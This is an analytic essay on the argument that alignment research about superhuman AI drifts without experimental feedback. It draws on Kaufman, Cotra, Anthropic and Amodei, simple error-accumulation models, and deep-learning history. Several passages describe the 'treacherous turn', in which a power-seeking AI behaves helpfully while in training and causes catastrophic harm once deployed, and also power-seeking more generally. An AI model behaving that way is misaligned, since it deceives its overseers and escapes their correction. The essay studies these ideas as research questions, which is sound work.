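# The feedback-loop argument against alignment research that only superhuman systems could test

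## The argument and the research it is aimed at

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of it deals with models already in use, such as chatbots that flatter or deceive people. Some deals with superhuman systems, meaning AI systems more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No superhuman system exists yet, so nobody can experiment on one. Proponents of the feedback-loop argument object to this second kind of research. They claim that research without contact with real models accumulates errors and should therefore get little weight or effort. Feedback here means a result that the researcher does not control, which can show that a claim is wrong and leads to its revision.

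*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) uses the term "powerful AI" for roughly the level of capability at issue. Such a model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and could run as millions of copies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which trains some of the largest AI models, thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. Narrowly superhuman models, which exceed people in only one domain, have existed for years. AlphaGo Zero, for example, plays Go better than any human.

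Present models can test some claims but not others. In a "treacherous turn", a power-seeking system recognises that it is in training, acts helpfully because it must do so to survive, and causes catastrophic harm once it knows that training is over. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, regards this as the scariest single source of risk from AI. No present model could refute the claim that a sufficiently capable system would do this. Good behaviour from a present model is what one would expect if the claim were true, but also if the model were harmless. If a present model misbehaves clumsily, it may simply not be capable enough for the claim to apply.

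One testable claim is that a language model will produce worse text if its developers optimise it too hard against a score learned from human judgments. Cotra describes an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues (2020) that tests this directly. They used such a score to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Moderate training produced better summaries than the posters' own, while excessive optimisation produced repetitive and offensive ones. If the summaries had kept improving however much the researchers optimised, the claim would have been false of that model. Such an experiment is a discriminating test, meaning that its outcome is much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

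Claims like the treacherous turn come mostly from conceptual research, which proceeds by argument, definition and thought experiment and doesn't rely mainly on experiments or formal proof to check its claims. Cotra uses the term for pen-and-paper work that often combines mathematics with philosophy and usually seeks a "one shot" solution, a single method that would work however capable the model becomes. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses it more narrowly, for alignment research that people can't evaluate through experiments or formal methods. The narrower definition is more convenient here because a proof can expose a mistake even where nobody can run an experiment.

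Critics have most often aimed the argument at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and its programme on the foundations of reasoning and decision. Kaufman (2017), in *Superintelligence Risk Project*, reproduces a summary of the case for that programme by Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the funder Open Philanthropy. In Dewey's summary, developers may be unable to intervene once an AI system is capable enough, and even minor mistakes in its design are likely to be catastrophic. Developers who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes, so they should obtain that account first. Dewey adds that the case does not rest on any specific prediction of how a system would fail. This makes the case hard to test, because an experimenter has no particular failure to look for.

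### From a 2015 talk to the laboratories

An early version of the argument comes from a talk that Jeff Kaufman gave at an effective altruism conference in 2015. Kaufman (2022) quotes the passage in *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"*. He asked how people working on AI risk would know whether they were making progress. They theorise that a safe AI needs certain properties, judge that certain theorems would help to secure those properties, and prove the theorems. Mathematicians may even think highly of the work. But if the researchers misjudged which mathematics would be useful, they have no way to find out, and "Everything will still seem like it's going well." Kaufman was criticising the step from the theorem to the AI system, not the proofs, which other mathematicians can check.

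Kaufman explained in 2022 that he had been criticising mainly MIRI. He also withdrew much of his conclusions about existential risks (risks to humanity's survival), but not his point about feedback. In 2015 he had recommended work on global poverty, partly because its results are easier to see. He later thought he had overlooked that investigating poorly understood risks was itself a strong candidate for funding, because it could reveal what would help.

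*Conversation with Michael Littman* (Kaufman, 2017) reports an interview from that year with Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University who works on machine learning. Littman worried that the people concerned with AI risk were making deductions that were consistent with one another but that nobody was testing in the world. Kaufman paraphrases his conclusion as "Since we can't tell if that's progress, it probably isn't." When asked whether he meant MIRI, Littman replied that its work was one example of the approach he doubted.

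Going from "can't tell" to "probably isn't" requires a further assumption. Without evidence about a line of research, an observer's initial estimate of its chance of success stays the same, and that estimate is below one half only if most untested lines of research fail. Littman gave a reason for a low initial estimate in a follow-up email. He wrote that extrapolation has worked well in physics, where scientists can infer the structure of faraway galaxies, but that it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity and too easy to misinterpret introspections about it.

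Other machine-learning researchers Kaufman consulted that summer were also generally negative about MIRI's approach, to the extent they knew it. They did not think such theoretical work could make progress without grounding in real systems. This evidence is informal, and Kaufman found that highly qualified researchers disagreed massively even about how capable AI systems were at the time.

Kaufman also described existing work in closer contact with real systems, which aimed to make current machine-learning systems safer, for example by having them learn a reward function from people instead of relying on one written by hand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, set out several approaches of this kind, and Kaufman later credited it with an enormous impact on the field. Cotra notes that until about 2019, researchers had access to hardly any models that could exceed human performance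 on "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice, which no simple formula can score. The main alignment agendas took shape before then. OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 changed what research was possible, and in 2021 Cotra called on researchers to practise on existing models with more knowledge than the people supervising them. She guessed that funders and peers would find it easier to judge whether a paper in this area made progress than whether conceptual research did. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, drafted a summary in the comments under her post that presents the proposal as an answer to the objection that good safety work is hard without feedback loops, and links that objection to Kaufman's talk.

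Cotra made a weaker claim than Littman. She supported conceptual research, expected empirical researchers to test some of its proposals, and was very uncertain how much practice on existing models would help with the treacherous turn.

Anthropic made the preference for experiment its research policy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company wrote that rapid progress in science and engineering is hard without close contact with the object of study. It called repeated checking against "ground truth", the facts about a claim or method, "usually crucial" for scientific progress, and said its main source of ground truth was experiments in training and evaluating models. It reasoned that there are so many possible AI systems, safety failures and safety techniques that someone working from theory alone could easily focus on problems that never arise or miss large ones that do. A footnote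 gives the history of neural networks as an example. Anthropic still saw a place for theoretical and conceptual research, and said that good experiments often make better theory possible.

The company has a stake in this view. It holds that serious safety research needs the largest models and gives this as a major reason for its existence, though it concedes that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It has also acknowledged that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, which weakens the case for relying on experiments.

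In 2023, some people who took the danger from superhuman systems seriously made a blunter complaint. Nearly all progress in deep learning, the technique behind present models, had come from experiment and often from crude tricks, so they expected progress in alignment to come the same way. They thought abstract work on decision theory, cut off from actual models, was unlikely to produce it. They still wanted research on superhuman systems to continue, with theorists identifying methods that might work when humans can no longer supervise a model reliably, and experimenters testing those methods on existing models.

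Amodei, who heads a leading laboratory, expresses this view in a 2026 essay. He disputes the claim that training will inevitably lead powerful systems to seek power. Its proponents usually reason that power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained to achieve many different goals will learn to seek power in general. Amodei objects that they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He thinks people who do not build AI systems every day greatly underestimate how easily a clean-sounding story turns out to be wrong. One hidden assumption in this argument, he says, is that a model pursues a single narrow goal. He reports that Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text.

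Amodei's evidence comes from present models, so it counts against the story only to the extent that later systems resemble them. He still holds a more moderate version of the worry, which is that models develop many strange behaviours and some of these will be coherent and destructive, so misalignment is a real risk. Littman thought human-level AI was many breakthroughs away, while Amodei thinks something beyond it may be close. Both distrust long deductions that nobody has tested, so one can accept the feedback-loop argument without believing that the danger is remote.

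### The premises

None of these writers sets out the argument step by step, but their combined remarks give the steps below. The last two are meant to follow from the first three.

1. Long research makes errors that its authors cannot see.
2. Only contact with the thing studied removes those errors.
3. The superhuman system does not exist, and present models cannot stand in for it.
4. So errors accumulate, and nobody can tell progress from drift.
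5. So effort should go to work that researchers can test, or the research should wait.

A body of research drifts when errors enter it faster than anyone removes them, taking it further from the truth. A stand-in is a current model or experimental set-up that researchers use in place of a superhuman system. A result found on a stand-in transfers if it also holds for the superhuman system.

Few people would dispute premise 1. Premise 2 depends mostly on the word "only", which is much stronger than Anthropic's "usually crucial". A counterexample or a failed proof can also remove an error, and neither requires a superhuman system.

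Premise 3 combines the fact that nobody has a superhuman system to study with a much more doubtful claim about how far present models can stand in for one. How well findings transfer from present models may vary from problem to problem. Anthropic's position is mixed. The company wrote that many of its most serious concerns might arise only with near-human-level systems, but it also planned to train dangerous properties such as deception into small models to study them.

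Premises 3 and 5 are also in tension. If present models cannot stand in for superhuman systems at all, then we cannot learn anything about superhuman systems from experiments on present models, and moving effort to testable work does not help with the original problem. Littman accepted this consequence, which on his view leaves waiting as the only option. Kaufman asked him about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Littman had only skimmed. Littman thought that getting better at specifying what people care about was a great research problem and useful today, but not useful for long-term safety, because nobody knows what human-level AI would look like.

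Cotra and Anthropic avoid the difficulty by weakening premise 3 to allow that present models can, to some extent, stand in for superhuman ones. But a model that can stand in for an experimenter's purposes can sometimes also be used to test a theorist's claim. If so, conceptual research can get some feedback, and the argument applies fully only to claims for which nobody has found a usable stand-in, perhaps including the treacherous turn.

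### Three conclusions of different strength

People who use the argument do not all draw the same conclusion from it, and the possible conclusions need different amounts of support.

The most modest version of the argument, which Kaufman made in 2015, is that we cannot tell whether the research is making progress. The research could still be going very well, since people cannot distinguish a correct theory from an incorrect one if they can check neither. But the argument does give a reason to be less confident in the results, which is how Amodei uses it against predictions of inevitable power-seeking.

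A stronger conclusion is that the research gets worse over time. Lack of feedback is not enough to establish this, because errors must also enter faster than criticism and proof remove them, and later work must build on the earlier mistakes. Ten results that each assume the one before are more at risk than ten separate essays, because an early error can undermine the results that follow. Littman's "probably isn't" is a stronger claim than not knowing whether the research is progressing, but it is weaker than this conclusion, since research can fail to progress without getting worse.

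The practical conclusion, that the research should not be done now, requires comparing it with other uses of the same people and money and judging what would be lost by waiting. A funder could admit that nobody can measure progress on the treacherous turn and still pay for work on it, because the stakes are high and no better approach is available. Another funder could reject the idea of drift and still prefer experiments because they yield more per year of work. Anthropic expected empirically grounded research to have the most relevance and impact, which ranks conceptual research lower without excluding it. Carlsmith, who wants AI systems to take over much of alignment research, is most optimistic about automating the research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods. He would then use a great deal of that research to help automate the conceptual part safely.

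### Two complaints that resemble it

The feedback-loop argument concerns which tests are available and when. It is easily confused with the charge that conceptual alignment research is unfalsifiable in principle, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. The treacherous turn is falsifiable when stated carefully. If developers built many highly capable systems, gave them real opportunities to seize power, and saw none of them do so over a long period, that would be strong evidence against the claim. But this evidence would come too late to guide the research, and if the claim is true, the test may cause a catastrophe. Showing that a claim is falsifiable does not answer the argument, because a researcher can spend ten years on a falsifiable claim without encountering the evidence that would refute it.

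Another complaint is that AI developers do not use the research, but use is not a reliable sign of correctness. Developers may ignore a correct result because it applies to systems they have not built yet, or because it costs too much to implement. They may also adopt a technique because it improves a product, and learn very little from its success about whether it would work on a superhuman system. Training on human feedback, the method in the Reddit experiment, is useful in products, but it relies on people who can judge the output. Its success on short summaries does not show whether it would work when the output is too complicated for people to assess.

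## Why reasoning that nothing can contradict is expected to drift

Two small models illustrate how research could drift if it introduces hidden errors (premise 1) that only contact with the thing studied removes (premise 2). The models use invented numbers, so they show what follows from certain assumptions but don't measure anything about alignment research.

### A chain of inferences

Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 steps, and each step independently has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that every step so far is right falls below one half at step 14, and by step 20 it is about 36% (0.95^20). The weakness of the whole chain is easy to miss because a reader who examines any single step will find it convincing and will usually be correct.

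Now suppose that someone checks each step and repairs four errors in five. Each step then fails 1% of the time instead of 5%, and the chance that all 20 hold rises to about 82%. That chance doesn't fall below one half until the chain reaches 69 steps.

The check could be an experiment, a proof or a hostile reader, as long as it catches mistakes that the author missed. A second reader with the same blind spots would miss the same mistakes, so the chance stays at 36%. If a step in the chain is wrong, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

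### An error that moves at each step

The chain describes one argument. A research programme lasts for years, and its later work starts from its earlier results. Let x(t) be the programme's error after t steps of work, where 0 means that its view is correct, and let the error change as follows:

x(t+1) = (1 − k)x(t) + b + noise

Here b is a bias, a constant push in one direction at every step. The noise is random error that averages zero. The correction strength, k, is the share of the existing error that feedback removes at each step.

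With k = 0, errors add up. A programme that starts with no error has a mean error of bt after t steps, and the variance of its error is t times the noise variance, so both grow without limit. With k between 0 and 1, the mean error levels off at b/k, where correction removes as much as the bias adds. The variance levels off at the noise variance divided by 1 − (1 − k)².

The table gives the results after 100 steps with b = 0.1 and a noise variance of 1. The standard deviation is the spread of outcomes around the mean, and the typical error (the root mean square) combines the mean and the standard deviation.

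| Correction | Mean error | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 10 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Weak (k = 0.02) | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Strong (k = 0.2) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Strong, towards a wrong target at 5 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.7 |

The bias is a tenth of the size of the random error in a single step, so nobody would notice it in one paper. After 100 uncorrected steps, the bias contributes as much to the total error as chance does, and after that it contributes more. Without any bias, random errors would still accumulate in an uncorrected programme, reaching a standard deviation of 10 after 100 steps, but they would not favour any particular direction.

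Even weak correction reduces error a lot. With k at a tenth of its strong value, the typical error after 100 steps is less than half of what it is with no correction, and it never grows past a fixed limit. To show that errors grow without limit, a critic has to show that conceptual research gets practically no correction, not just less than experimental science does.

Late correction can also work. If a programme runs for 50 steps with no correction and then gets strong correction for 10, its mean error falls from 5 to about 1. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the historical case of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that was widely accepted in the nineteenth century. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Some alignment research may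 get late correction too. Carlsmith points out that as models have improved, researchers have become better able to test hypotheses from older theoretical discussions of deception and of scalable oversight (methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable models).

Physicists lost little except time by believing in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on the same process to expose their mistakes. If researchers judge a dangerous system to be safe, they may discover the mistake only from how the system behaves after its developers have deployed it.

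Feedback can also move a programme towards a wrong target w instead of the truth, in which case its mean error settles at w + b/k. With w = 5 and strong correction, this is 5.5. The spread of results is the same as with correct feedback, so researchers who compare their results with one another would see the same close agreement in both cases. Whether wrong feedback is worse than none depends on how long the work continues. After 10 steps the typical error is about 5.2 with the wrong target and 3.3 with no correction, but after 100 steps the uncorrected programme is much further off. The argument therefore requires feedback on the right question, which experiments on real models do not always provide.

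### Where a constant bias could come from

A bias accumulates instead of partly cancelling out as random mistakes do. One possible source of bias is a preference for elegant theories. Researchers tend to accept a simple, general argument but keep looking for flaws in a messy one, so mistakes that make a theory neater survive longer. A theory can also affect measurements. *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* mentions a case from evolutionary biology, in which published estimates of the heritability of sexually selected traits were low for many years, then suddenly rose when new mathematical models predicted high values. The new models may have led biologists to measure better, but the timing suggests that expectations also affected the estimates.

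Status is another possible source of drift. A junior researcher usually gains more by extending a respected colleague's framework than by spending a year showing that it fails, particularly if no experiment could settle the dispute. Selection also contributes, because people who find the case for danger from superhuman systems unconvincing mostly do not become alignment researchers, and the field loses many of its most likely critics. Critics outside the field are selected too, since a computer scientist who thinks the danger is remote has little reason to study the arguments closely.

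Selection can create bias even among people doing their best. *The natural selection of bad science* discusses why scientists keep running studies with low statistical power, which are unlikely to detect the effects they look for. Some scientists may do so deliberately, to publish more. Others sincerely believe in the poor methods, and research traditions in which scientists believe this crowd out rival traditions in the job market and in journals. The misunderstandings that survive seem to be ones that make positive results more likely, whether true or false. Misunderstandings that hurt careers are much less common. Errors of this kind all bias results in the same direction, as b does in the model.

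A field can also make its own errors harder to correct by leaving negative results unpublished. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* models how a scientific community comes to accept a claim as fact. In one version of the model, if scientists publish fewer than about a tenth of their negative results, demanding stronger evidence does not protect against accepting false claims. If the false-positive rate is higher and fewer than about three in ten negative results are published, demanding stronger evidence makes the community more likely to accept false claims. By analogy, a research community that rarely hears objections cannot make up for this by collecting more arguments in favour.

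Published criticism may also have little effect. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* lists learning styles and the Hawthorne effect among claims that spread through academic publications for decades despite fundamental flaws. Later citations tend to affirm such claims, which counteracts the criticism. A refutation therefore adds to k only if researchers revise their work in response.

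These studies concern fields that have data, so they don't measure the bias in conceptual alignment research, but they do show that experiments alone do not prevent bias. Bowkis and colleagues expect bias in empirical alignment research too, because researchers cannot safely observe what matters most to them, whether a highly capable system would cause serious harm if it could. They have to measure something else, such as a model's honesty on a set of test questions, and then judge how much the result says about the system. Making models more capable is easier, because developers can train a model, score it on a benchmark and adjust the training.

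The same authors think delegating alignment research to AI agents could add to the bias, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

### When expert judgement deserves trust

When nobody can run a test, researchers have to rely partly on their judgement of what is plausible. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when such judgement deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often flawed, while Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed.

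Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires a regular environment, in which observable cues are reliably related to what happens next, and prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Fire commanders have both, since there are usually signs that a building is about to collapse and they attend many fires. Nurses in neonatal intensive care also have both, and some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive.

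Long-term political forecasters do not work in a regular environment. Kahneman and Klein cite a fifteen-year study in which Philip Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced experts forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, and think large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

Experts cannot tell from their own confidence whether they meet the conditions. Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality, and evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy" tends to make people too confident. This supports the worry Littman expressed to Kaufman about consistent but untested deductions. A theorist who spends ten years removing contradictions from a theory will probably become more confident in it, even if it is no closer to the truth.

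Nobody studying superhuman systems meets the practice condition, because nobody has ever observed such a system. Whether the environment is regular enough is an open question. Developers design and record the training of AI systems, so these systems may be easier to predict than political history. However, Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* argues that strong optimisation pushes the world towards otherwise improbable states, which people tend to leave out when they predict from what they see now. If so, cues that are reliable in present models may fail in superhuman ones.

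Researchers who train and test present models are much better placed, since they often learn within hours or days whether a guess was right. But their skill may not extend to superhuman systems. Kahneman and Klein describe "fractionated expertise", in which professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not at others that look similar. Financial and intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term ones is slow, sparse and ambiguous. The confidence they earn on the short-term judgements then carries over to the long-term ones. This weakens Amodei's appeal to the experience of people who build AI systems every day, at least as evidence about the behaviour of far more capable systems. It also applies to Littman's estimate that human-level AI is many breakthroughs away.

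Feedback does not help people who fail to act on it. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure when he assessed the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein studied judgements that come to mind without explicit reasoning. Conceptual researchers write their arguments down, so others can criticise them line by line, which may provide some of the correction that unaided intuition lacks. Such criticism helps least with choosing starting assumptions and judging whether an abstract description fits a real AI system. Written arguments on those points often end in an appeal to what seems plausible.

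### Separate arguments for the same conclusion

One objection to the chain model is that several separate arguments may support a conclusion, any of which would be enough. Each added argument then strengthens the conclusion, unlike an added step in a chain, which weakens it. The case for MIRI's programme is somewhat like this, since it doesn't rest on any single predicted failure.

Holden Karnofsky drew a related distinction in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), written for GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. The entry *Sequence vs. cluster thinking* quotes his description of "sequence thinking", in which a person takes a best guess on each of several key questions and accepts whatever the guesses jointly imply. In "cluster thinking", according to the entry, a person weighs the conclusions of several perspectives against one another, and some of these perspectives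 may be crude comparisons with past cases.

A web of arguments protects a conclusion only if the arguments can fail separately. Suppose there are five arguments, each with a 40% chance of being sound, and one sound argument is enough. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is about 92%. Now suppose all five rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true, and each has an 80% chance of being sound if it is true. Each argument still has a 40% chance of being sound, but the chance that at least one is sound falls to about 50%. Adding more arguments that share the assumption cannot raise that chance above 50%.

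Bowkis and colleagues describe the same danger in assessments of AI safety. Ten papers may each give evidence that a new system is not secretly pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten rely on the same framework for understanding AI behaviour, and the framework is wrong, a reader who counts them as independent will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues add that some shared assumptions, such as two papers using the same technique, are easy to spot, while others will be unknown. Researchers who read the same books and trained under the same people are likely to share some of the unknown ones. The web is therefore a good answer to the chain model only if the arguments come from really different starting points, rather than all from a single group.

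### Long chains in mathematics

Mathematicians build arguments far longer than 20 steps, usually without any experiment, and their results last. Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier review of research on expertise that lists mathematicians, physicists, chess masters and livestock judges among the professions with real expertise. The same review lists clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among the professions whose experienced members perform poorly.

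Mathematicians can remove errors without experiments, because a proof allows other people to check each step. This is consistent with the chain model. If checking makes each step 99.99% reliable, a chain of 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance of holding throughout. Carlsmith groups mathematics with the experimental sciences because the methods for evaluating it are strong and well established. He also excludes Einstein's work on relativity from conceptual research because, although it was a great conceptual advance, physicists could evaluate it through its predictions and its mathematics.

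Carlsmith thinks people have a much weaker record in philosophy, in forecasting the distant future and in some political debates, where they evaluate claims mainly by thinking and arguing about them. He believes this gives some signal, and that there has been progress, but disagreement in these fields is widespread and persistent. Philosophers often agree about which work is good while disagreeing about the answers, so a philosophy student gets feedback on the quality of an argument rather than on whether its conclusion is true.

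Conceptual alignment research resembles mathematics when it proves theorems from precise definitions, but arguing that those definitions describe a future AI system is more like philosophy. The track record of mathematics is therefore a reason to trust the theorems, but not the claim that their definitions describe such a system.

### Questions that come before any test

Some alignment researchers object to the emphasis on feedback. A feedback loop needs a goal, a way to measure how far off it is, and a way to get closer. Engineers usually have all three, but scientists in a new field may not know what to measure or which question to ask. Alignment researchers still lack precise, agreed definitions of intelligence, agency and deception.

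Charles Darwin is the usual example. When he sailed on the *Beagle*, he assumed, like almost all naturalists of his time, that species were permanent. He could not have tested the idea that species change because he had not yet thought of it. On this view, the hard part of early science is staying with a vague puzzle for years, often with little to show colleagues or funders. Researchers who must always have a clear test will drop such puzzles or replace them with the nearest question they can measure.

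Some readers raised this objection to *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, an essay on training people to reason better. The essay's defenders replied that alignment researchers were already moving away from the harder problems and towards machine-learning projects with easy feedback. They proposed inventing better feedback for the hard problems. One of the objectors conceded that Michael Faraday was a counterexample. Faraday worked in constant contact with his experiments and was also exceptionally good at finding new questions.

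The objection points to a real limit of the second model, in which x measures the distance from the answer to a fixed question. The equation does not represent discovering a better question, and a programme with strong correction might converge on the answer to a question that does not matter.

Darwin had no way to test his eventual theory on the voyage, but he could examine what he was studying. He collected specimens and fossils that he had not chosen to fit a theory, and he tried to predict what rock formations he would find before he reached them. A theorist of superhuman systems can collect comparable evidence only from present models. Darwin's case is also poor evidence of how often such work succeeds, because historians remember the long, solitary inquiries that founded a science far better than the many that came to nothing.

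Darwin's example is a good reason to fund people who cannot yet say what would prove them wrong, but a weaker reason to believe their conclusions. People accepted his theory because of evidence that he and others gathered after he had formed it.

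## What deep learning's history shows about prediction without experiment

People who believe premise 2, that only contact with the thing studied removes hidden errors, often cite deep learning, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, does in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. They observe that deep learning advanced mostly through experiment, but this is mainly evidence about where useful inventions came from. Supporting premise 2 requires evidence that the predictions people made by reasoning about neural networks were often wrong, and that the errors lasted until somebody ran an experiment.

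### Local minima

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them in small steps that reduce the network's error. Training can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though much better settings exist. In the mid-2000s, many researchers thought this made neural networks hopeless to train. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recalls in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016) that it was hard then to publish work on neural networks or to interest graduate students in them.

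Experience seemed to support the fear, since attempts to train networks with more than two or three layers had often failed. In a 2007 chapter quoted on a Simon Fraser University course page, Yann LeCun and Bengio called local minima or plateaus "a common explanation" for the difficulty.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that the main obstacle to training was saddle points. The slope is zero at a saddle point, as it is at a local minimum, but the error still falls in some directions. A simplified calculation shows why saddle points should be far more common than local minima. Suppose that at a point of zero slope, the error is equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently of the others. The chance that it curves up in every direction, as at a local minimum,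 is one in four with two directions and about one in a million with 20, and a network has many thousands. Training can escape from a saddle point, but the error is often nearly flat around it, so progress slows and the network appears to be stuck in a local minimum.

To test this, Dauphin and colleagues trained a small network on shrunken images from two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten categories), and searched for points where the error had zero slope. The higher the error at such a point, the larger the share of directions in which the error curved down. Poor local minima would have had high error and no downward directions.

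In the same year, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) tried a simpler test in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*. They took a network's weights before and after training and measured the error at points along the straight line between them. They found no significant obstacle on this path for several modern networks. Bengio wrote in 2016 that researchers had dispelled the "myth" about local minima only in the past year, so the belief had lasted at least eight years after the 2007 chapter.

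The straight-line result was less general than it looked. In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle (2020) found that the line was an easy route to a good solution only on MNIST. For CIFAR-10 networks, the error stayed at the level of random guessing until near the end of the line. For a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, it stayed there until the very end. These networks still trained well, so the finding did not revive the old fear. But the experiment on small networks that had corrected one mistake had also wrongly suggested that the straight-line result would hold generally.

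### More parameters than data

Researchers also expected a network with more parameters than training examples to overfit, meaning that it would memorise its examples and do badly on new ones. This expectation came from statistical learning theory, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains for philosophers. The theory studies the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new examples from the same source. The capacity of a class of models is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. A central theorem guarantees that if the capacity is finite, then with enough data the gap will probably be small for every model in the class, whatever the source of the data. There is no such guarantee if the capacity is infinite.

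Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this explained the success of real networks. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might carry the label "truck". They changed nothing else. The table gives results for networks trained without the usual techniques for preventing overfitting. Random guessing gives a test accuracy of 10%.

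| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, so each network had more than 20 parameters per image. All three could memorise random labels. When trained on the true labels, they fitted the training images perfectly, yet still classified new images far better than chance. An Inception network also reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million ImageNet images labelled at random from 1,000 categories.

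Because the experiment changed only the labels, an explanation that depends only on the network's size or the training method has to predict the same generalisation gap for true and random labels. But Inception's gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Size also fails to explain the differences between the networks, since the largest of the three did worst on the true labels. The usual techniques for preventing overfitting helped only a little. Using two of them together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%.

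Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues measured how test error changes as models grow. Test error fell and then rose, as statisticians expected, until the models were just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. As models grew further, test error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. Belkin suggests it occurs because a large enough class contains many models that fit the data perfectly, and training can pick a smooth one. Critics have replied that, for several methods other than deep learning, the second fall disappears if one measures capacity differently.

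None of these experiments refuted a theorem. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the theorem gives the conditions for a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. A class of models without that guarantee may still do well on the data people actually have. Classical theory also did not equate a model's capacity with its parameter count. For example, the family of curves sin(*ax*) has one parameter, *a*, but infinite capacity. The mistake was to infer from the lack of a guarantee that the models would fail. Kaufman worried about a similar step in alignment research, from a theorem to a real system.

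Some theorists had doubted the expectation well before 2016. In the 1990s Peter Bartlett proved a bound on the generalisation gap for one type of network that depended on the size of its weights rather than their number. In 2014 Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues argued from experiments that something other than a network's size mainly controls its capacity. Researchers later found that others had observed double descent decades before Belkin's paper. Evidence against the expectation was available for about 20 years before most of the field noticed it.

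### What theory now says about large models

Researchers still disagree about why large networks do well on new data. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) found no satisfactory explanation, despite the large effort that followed the random-label experiments. Theorists have since made some progress. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, study a learner that averages the predictions of all the parameter settings of a network, giving more weight to those that fit the data. They prove that its average extra error per example, compared with someone who knows the true source of the data, is at most

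ε² + (1/n) log₂(1/w)

Here n is the number of examples, and w is the share of all parameter settings whose predictions lie within a distance ε² of the truth. The total number of parameters does not appear in the formula. If only one setting in 2^1000 is close enough to the truth, that adds 1,000 bits of error in total, or 0.02 bits per example over 50,000 examples. In a deep network, a huge number of settings make the same predictions, so w can be large for simple patterns even when the network could also represent very complicated ones.

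The proof applies to an average over many settings, not to a single network trained in the ordinary way, though Feder and colleagues describe a training method that approximates the average. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the true source exactly. The formula doesn't show that w is large for photographs or English text. The paper supports that empirical claim mostly by observing that modern networks suit naturally occurring data.

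Sterkenburg and colleagues, writing in August 2026, find a similar gap in a popular family of explanations, which hold that training selects simple models from those that fit the data, and that simple models do better on new data. The first claim has been proved in special cases, such as linear regression with at least as many features as examples, where the usual training method picks the solution with the smallest weights. But how simple a model looks depends on the language used to describe it, and the three philosophers know of no theorem that connects such simplicity to success on new data. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a large assumption look like a familiar principle.

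A single experiment therefore showed that the old explanation was wrong, but after ten years of further experiments, researchers still don't agree on a replacement. This weakens the claim that experimental work converges while conceptual work does not, at least for questions about why something happens.

### Adversarial examples

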